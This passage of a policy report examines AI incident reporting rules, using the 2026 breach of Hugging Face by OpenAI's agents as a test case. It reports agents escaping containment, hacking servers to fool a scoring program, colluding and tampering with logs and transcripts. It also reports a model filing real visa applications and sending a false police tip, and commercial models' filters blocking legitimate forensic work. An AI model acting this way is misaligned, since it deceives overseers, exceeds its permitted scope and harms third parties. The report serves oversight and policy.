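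The evidence for compelling companies to report is better. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. The laws cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption to avoid reporting even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

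Complaints are an imperfect measure, since many victims never complain, but they are much closer to actual harm than the count of reports that most reporting systems publish. The loophole is also a warning for AI laws, because companies read the exemption as broadly as its wording allowed and ignored its purpose. An AI reporting duty may have a weaker effect, however, because a model that deceives its developer is harder to define than a stolen customer database.

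The approaches taken in aviation and in the breach laws are compatible because they apply to different reporters. A company with a lot to lose needs a legal duty to report, and the railroads are an example of what happens without one. An employee who notices something the company has missed or hidden needs protection from punishment for reporting it.

### Who should report AI incidents

CSET's 2024 proposal combines three channels for reporting to a body outside the company concerned. The law would require organisations to report certain incidents. Professionals and organisations could report anything the law did not cover, and members of the public, journalists and watchdogs would have a separate, simple channel. CSET argued that each channel leaves gaps if used alone.

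The events of 2026 support this. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of the recent cases through independent researchers, AI companies, companies that rogue agents had breached, and government evaluators. Any of them could have been the first to tell a government. For example, an outside laboratory was running the test in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies, so a reporting duty on developers alone might not have covered the laboratory, which knew what had happened.

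A public channel might receive fewer reports than CSET hoped. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer, and only 10% a government agency. People will probably complain to the chatbot company first. A government could require companies to take these complaints and pass on the serious ones. China already requires AI providers to give users a way to report problems.

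The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, wants governments to require reports only of precisely defined events and leave near misses to voluntary sharing. It set out this position in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, for safety and security purposes only. So far they share it among themselves, and the Forum says it is still exploring what to share with governments.

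The Forum's request for precise definitions is reasonable. It also argues that telling other companies about a problem should not create a duty to tell a regulator, because companies would then share less. This concern is reasonable too, and a law can address it by tying the duty to the event, so that a company must report a break-in whether or not it has told its competitors. The case for leaving all near misses to voluntary sharing is weaker. Medical device makers already have to report malfunctions that could kill someone if they happened again, and private exchanges among the Forum's members don't help a hospital or a small software company that uses the same model.

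The Forum's remaining concern is that short deadlines produce unreliable reports. The best answer comes from OpenAI, a Forum member. After one of its agents breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its internal investigation first (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

### Beyond the largest developers

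A duty on frontier developers also depends on their being able to see what their models are doing. They often can't with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration at the University of Toronto in which open-weight models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. The paper adds that developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were meant to run in unconstrained environments.

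Matias and Zhang criticise New York's RAISE Act because its coverage depends largely on the cost and computing power used to train a model. They would base coverage instead on how independently a system acts, what tools it can use and where it runs, and would collect reports from the whole chain of companies involved. A small firm that gives a cheap model access to its customers' bank accounts could then have a duty to report, even though it never trained a model.

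Pesticide reporting is a closer precedent for AI incident reporting than aviation is. Harm from a pesticide may appear far from the factory, and the US system draws on farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and most state governments. The drawback of a similar system for AI is that many small businesses would have to understand a new duty. Matias and Zhang propose making reports easier to file, but that won't help a firm that doesn't know it has had an incident. Starting with companies that host models or sell agents would be more practical, since they serve many customers and are more likely to keep logs.

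*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) suggests that existing regulators could act on many of the harms that reports reveal, and that reviewing their powers would show where new ones are needed. A single office that receives all the reports could still help the person reporting. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, for example, takes reports of chemical spills, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and sends each one to the right agency.

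### The US federal process

The US government began setting up its own process after an incident at Anthropic. The company was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. The model filed one visa application in May 2026 and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

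Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the department on 8 October. Around the same time, it told police in Philadelphia that a model had sent them a false tip about a murder in July. The police complained about the roughly two-month delay. Neither case caused the deaths or large losses that state laws mostly depend on.

On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's new task force on advanced AI, announced that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". They called this "not optional" but did not specify any penalty (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to build a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a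 model to ignore its safeguards). The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force's 120-day clock runs until mid-February 2027.

The "mandate" therefore rests on political pressure. Fischer and Presta could still write on 30 November that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such escapes. The pressure may work on companies that want the government's goodwill, but courts cannot enforce it.

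The recipient is also very different from aviation's. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force, and its leaders include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. A company that reports to this group is therefore telling a potential prosecutor what went wrong. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what engineers knew and when could be as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. In October, three technical agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, opened a separate voluntary channel for incidents and near misses. The institute writes standards and doesn't regulate AI companies, so its role is the closest American equivalent to NASA's in aviation.

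On 12 November the task force discussed letting critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy firms, disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Reuters. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a less well-sourced article on the news page of the software vendor Emergent, describes broader protection, with federal agencies advised to limit liability for 12 months for AI companies that report incidents.

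A bank that an agent attacks is a victim, while the agent's developer may be at fault, so their reports need different legal protection. Protecting the bank's report does the public little harm. Protection for the developer needs limits like those in aviation, such as requiring prompt reporting and excluding deliberate wrongdoing. Otherwise, a company could use a report to escape the consequences of carelessness. An older safeguard, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, is due to expire in December 2026. It gives companies legal protection when they exchange information about threats with one another and the government.

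### Telling the people affected

A good domestic reporting system would not ensure that other affected countries learn of an incident. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach a month after discovering it, in an email to a general public inbox. A report to a regulator in California or Brussels might not have reached the Australian officials who had to check their systems.

The US task force told Anthropic that it expected the company to inform the organisations affected as well as the public. A binding rule could require the same, with a shorter deadline than the one for a full report to the regulator. Governments would also have to staff a contact point for foreign developers and publish its details, so that an urgent warning does not depend on someone checking a general inbox.

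## What a report contains and what is done with it

Regulators need to decide how to respond to each incident report and to compare it with others. Some facts, such as which organisation the incident harmed, are available on the first day, but the cause of an AI failure may take weeks to establish. Whoever designs a reporting form must therefore decide how much to ask about causes initially and how much to leave for later.

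### The OECD's common form

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) presents a form, designed for the OECD, that any country can adopt. The form sets out what a report of an incident or hazard should contain. Anyone may use it, but it creates no duty to report.

They collected 88 possible questions from four sources: the OECD's system for classifying AI, its news-based incident monitor, its portal of product recalls, and the AI Incident Database. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of these and added 19 to fill gaps. The resulting 29 criteria fall into eight groups:

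- **Basic facts (nine):** these include the title, description, date, country, AI system and developer.
- **Harm (four):** severity, type, amount, and whether somebody used the system wrongly.
- **People and planet (three):** who was affected, any effect on human rights, and which of the OECD's AI principles the incident concerns.
- **Economic context (four):** industry, business function, critical infrastructure, and how widely the system was in use.
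- **Data (one):** any link to the training data.
- **Model (three):** any link to the model itself or to several AI systems interacting, and the terms on which people may use the system.
- **Task (two):** what the system was doing and how independently it could act.
- **Other information (three):** actions taken, steps to reproduce the incident, and anything else.

Only seven criteria are mandatory: the title, the description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the system and the company behind it are optional. Leaving these out makes sense for a benefits claimant who doesn't know which model a department uses, but not for a developer, who would know. Countries can make more of the criteria mandatory.

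The question about cause offers six main answers, and the reporter can choose several. The AI system may have caused the incident directly, contributed to it, or failed to act when it should have. People may also have relied on it too much or misused it, made a mistake in building or operating it, or used it in a way that broke the law. These answers help distinguish a faulty system from a careless operator, but they don't explain why the system failed. The boxes on training data and the model allow only a short answer.

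The severity levels, from lowest to highest, are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. Near misses have no separate level. The reporter also selects who is affected from groups such as consumers, children, workers and businesses.

The framework leaves each country to decide who must report, how quickly, and what the authority does next. Perset and colleagues suggest that governments may want to ask organisations with privileged access extra questions about causes and mitigations. None of the 29 criteria covers the date on which the company discovered the incident, which would also be useful to include.

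### How other forms ask about causes

The European Commission's draft *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) does ask for that date. It is a single template for first, follow-up and final reports. The provider starts by describing what went wrong, the effects and the likely cause. It can then add preliminary findings and say what it still plans to investigate. Only the final report has to include possible root causes and whether the provider has reviewed its risk assessment and still considers it adequate.

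The Commission published a second template, for general-purpose models with systemic risk, on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The law firm act legal lists its nine items. The first report covers seven of them:

1. when the incident started and ended;
2. the harm and its victims;
3. the chain of events;
4. the model;
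5. the available evidence;
6. the provider's response;
7. what the provider recommends that the authorities do.

The provider can submit the other two items later. One is a root cause analysis, including the inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. The other is any related pattern found in monitoring, such as data on near misses. The provider sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days.

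CSET's *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) sets out standard content for mandatory reports from companies and proposes that voluntary and citizen reports draw on it too. The OECD instead began with a form that almost anyone could complete and let countries add to it. The OECD's approach is better for the public, who rarely have technical records, while companies can reasonably be asked CSET's fuller set of questions. US state laws require little more from companies than a date and a short summary.

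### Filling in the form for the Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is a useful test of the OECD form. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the attack, but the company could not identify the model behind it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. The table uses only what the two companies had made public by that date.

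| OECD field | Entry as of 21 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Title (required) | AI models break into Hugging Face during a hacking test |
| Description (required) | Models left a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers to get test solutions |
| Link to the AI system (required) | Direct cause; whether operator error also contributed was unclear |
| Reporter (required) | OpenAI, as developer |
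| Supporting material (required) | The two companies' statements |
| Severity (required) | Incident; arguably a serious incident |
| Type of harm (required) | Economic or property |
| Date | Not given exactly; Hugging Face mentioned a weekend |
| AI system | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed, more capable model |
| Those affected | Business; Hugging Face was still checking for effects on customers and partners |
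| Amount of harm | Blank |
| Actions taken | Hugging Face closed the flaws and replaced credentials; OpenAI tightened its controls and alerted the maker of the software its models had exploited |
| Steps to reproduce | Blank |

Every required field has an entry, but a regulator still couldn't tell from the entries how worried to be. Arnold and Llerena's questions, some taken from the researcher Stephen Casper, better reveal what was missing. They asked how hard the escape was, what pushed the models to attempt it, and whether OpenAI had ignored earlier signs. The next table lists the main gaps and what later reports added.

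| Question | Public by 21 July | Added later |
|---|---|---|
| How hard was it to escape? | The models used a previously unknown software flaw | METR described how agents communicated through shared software, but did not assess the safeguards |
| What pushed the models to cheat? | The test prompted them to try complex attacks | METR found that many had impossible tasks and wanted to fool the scoring program |
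| When did OpenAI notice? | Its security team found unusual activity; no date | OpenAI said it learned of the breach a week afterwards |
| Had there been earlier signs? | Blank | OpenAI said it had missed several |
| When did OpenAI warn those affected? | Blank | METR did not cover this |
| Was the harm over? | On its own systems, Hugging Face said it had removed the intruder and rebuilt the affected machines; it was still checking whether the breach had affected customer or partner data | On 28 July OpenAI said its models had also accessed four accounts on other services; METR did not assess the full extent |
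| When would testing restart, and with what safeguards? | General promises of stronger protections; no date | OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model; METR did not assess its planned fixes |

### What METR's investigation could establish

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

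The investigation changed the explanation for the attack. In July OpenAI said its models had been trying to find the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Many had tasks that nobody could complete, because the test's creators had mistakenly included flawed exercises. This is good evidence for asking about root causes later, since OpenAI's first explanation was incomplete even though it had the logs and strong reasons to study them.

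OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, said it did not cover whether the safeguards worked, how far the agents had penetrated other systems, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The researchers also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

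The answers about detection and warning signs therefore come from the company itself. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. These admissions are embarrassing enough to be credible, but a regulator would want to know whether they are complete.

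Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI took a week to notice the breach. OpenAI therefore learned of the breach at about the time Hugging Face announced it, or later. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident would not have made the first warning come sooner.

### After the report arrives

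The authority first has to sort its reports and match those that describe the same event. The OECD's monitor has had trouble with this, and three of its entries cover the same breach of Hugging Face. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) is dated 20 July, before OpenAI's role was known. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated the next day, classes the event as disruption of critical infrastructure in its explanation but lists only economic and reputational harm in its harm field. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) includes Hugging Face among several breaches and states that no direct harm had yet occurred.

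The monitor relies on news stories and AI-generated labels, so trained staff with direct access to the companies should do better. They would still need a common reference number for each event. The Commission's high-risk form has a space for a reference number assigned by the authority.

Investigators then need unaltered records. In the Hugging Face case, agents faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, appearing to run one command while running another. The fakes were small tests and easy to notice. The agents also changed some activity logs, although the researchers did not see them alter the original source of the transcripts. A developer should therefore keep a copy of its logs where its agents cannot access it.

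Under EU law, Freshfields notes, the provider of a high-risk system must tell the authorities before altering it in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. Providers of the most capable models must keep their incident records for at least five years if they follow the Code of Practice.

An agency also needs software that can analyse the evidence. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded actions to examine and first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own servers and reconstructed the attack in hours. A government team that depended on commercial models could face the same problem during an emergency.

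For high-risk systems, Article 73 gives the national authority seven days after notification to take appropriate measures, which can include withdrawing a product from the market. The authority must also tell the Commission about every serious incident. But GovAI points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to share lessons routinely with the rest of the industry.

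### GovAI's recommendations and the objections to them

In September 2026 GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published a brief by Zaheed Kara with seven recommendations:

1. Make companies report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
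5. Specify which data frontier developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and spread the lessons across the industry.

The Hugging Face case supports the fourth and fifth especially well, because the victim spent days without knowing whose agents had attacked it, and the agents tampered with records. The third also has strong support, because METR could answer only the questions that OpenAI had agreed to.

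It is fair to object that requiring many such investigations would take a lot of work. Three people were able to do a useful one in six days on site, but they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. A full investigation of safeguards and damage would take much longer. Requiring investigations only in serious cases would keep the workload reasonable, provided somebody other than the developer decides which cases are serious.

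Companies also have trade secrets to protect. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 direct excerpts from its models' reasoning, while the private version of METR's report had over 100. A regulator could receive the full version of a report under confidentiality rules and publish a shorter one, which would protect those secrets without letting the company decide what the government sees.

Legal exposure is harder to deal with. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts this will hold in practice. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from reporting. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages if they report in good faith. The deposit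 is a clever way to discourage companies from joining for show, though a large developer might barely notice losing it. Legal protection should cover reporting but leave victims free to sue over the harm itself.

### Sharing reports without multiplying them

A report does little good if the office that receives it can neither act on it nor pass it to one that can. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of internal use, since the federal government handles most threats to national security. They also point out that the EU AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. The UK and the US could each seek such an agreement.

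Reporting to a government is also separate from warning other developers. Frontier developers have agreed to share safety information with each other, but the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they use the agreement in practice. A regulator could send short technical warnings itself, removing the company's name where possible.

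US cybersecurity shows the problems that arise when each agency writes its own reporting rules. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies. One attack on a bank or hospital can require several reports with different definitions, deadlines and forms, while the staff who file them are also trying to stop the attack. Agencies then hold partial records that are hard to combine. The department recommended a common definition, deadline and form.

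AI rules could easily go the same way. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computer systems might trigger reports under AI, cybersecurity, privacy and medical device law. The European Commission's high-risk form asks which other authorities have already received a report, which helps them coordinate but doesn't save the company any work. The Commission also wants to align its reporting with the OECD framework, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). A single form that officials pass to each relevant agency would be better still.

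In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how organisations should respond to AI incidents. In a May 2026 presentation, *AI Incident Response*, it asked whether existing cybersecurity guidance was enough. One of the two initial projects it planned would update that guidance for attacks on AI systems. That would help a company whose model is stolen, but in the Hugging Face breach the AI was the attacker. The voluntary channel that NIST and two other technical agencies opened in October is broader, since it accepts near misses as well as incidents. Its value will depend on whether companies use it without being legally required to, and whether the agencies turn reports into advice that others can follow.

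### What governments have published

Governments have disclosed very little about the AI incident reports they receive. OpenAI is known to have told the European Commission about the Hugging Face breach and the German wiki, but neither the Commission nor California appears to have published the total number of reports it has received. The public therefore can't tell whether few reports are known because there are few reportable incidents, because the rules are narrow or because companies don't comply.

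Publishing the details lets outsiders add to them. According to the AI Incident Database, researchers at Parse published their own technical reconstruction of the agents' activity on 25 September. OpenAI said the findings were consistent with activity it was already investigating. The database had to infer the date of the breach, which any official form could have supplied, from Hugging Face's mention of a weekend.

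From January 2027, California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The first annual report may contain very little, because the law's threshold excluded even the Hugging Face breach.
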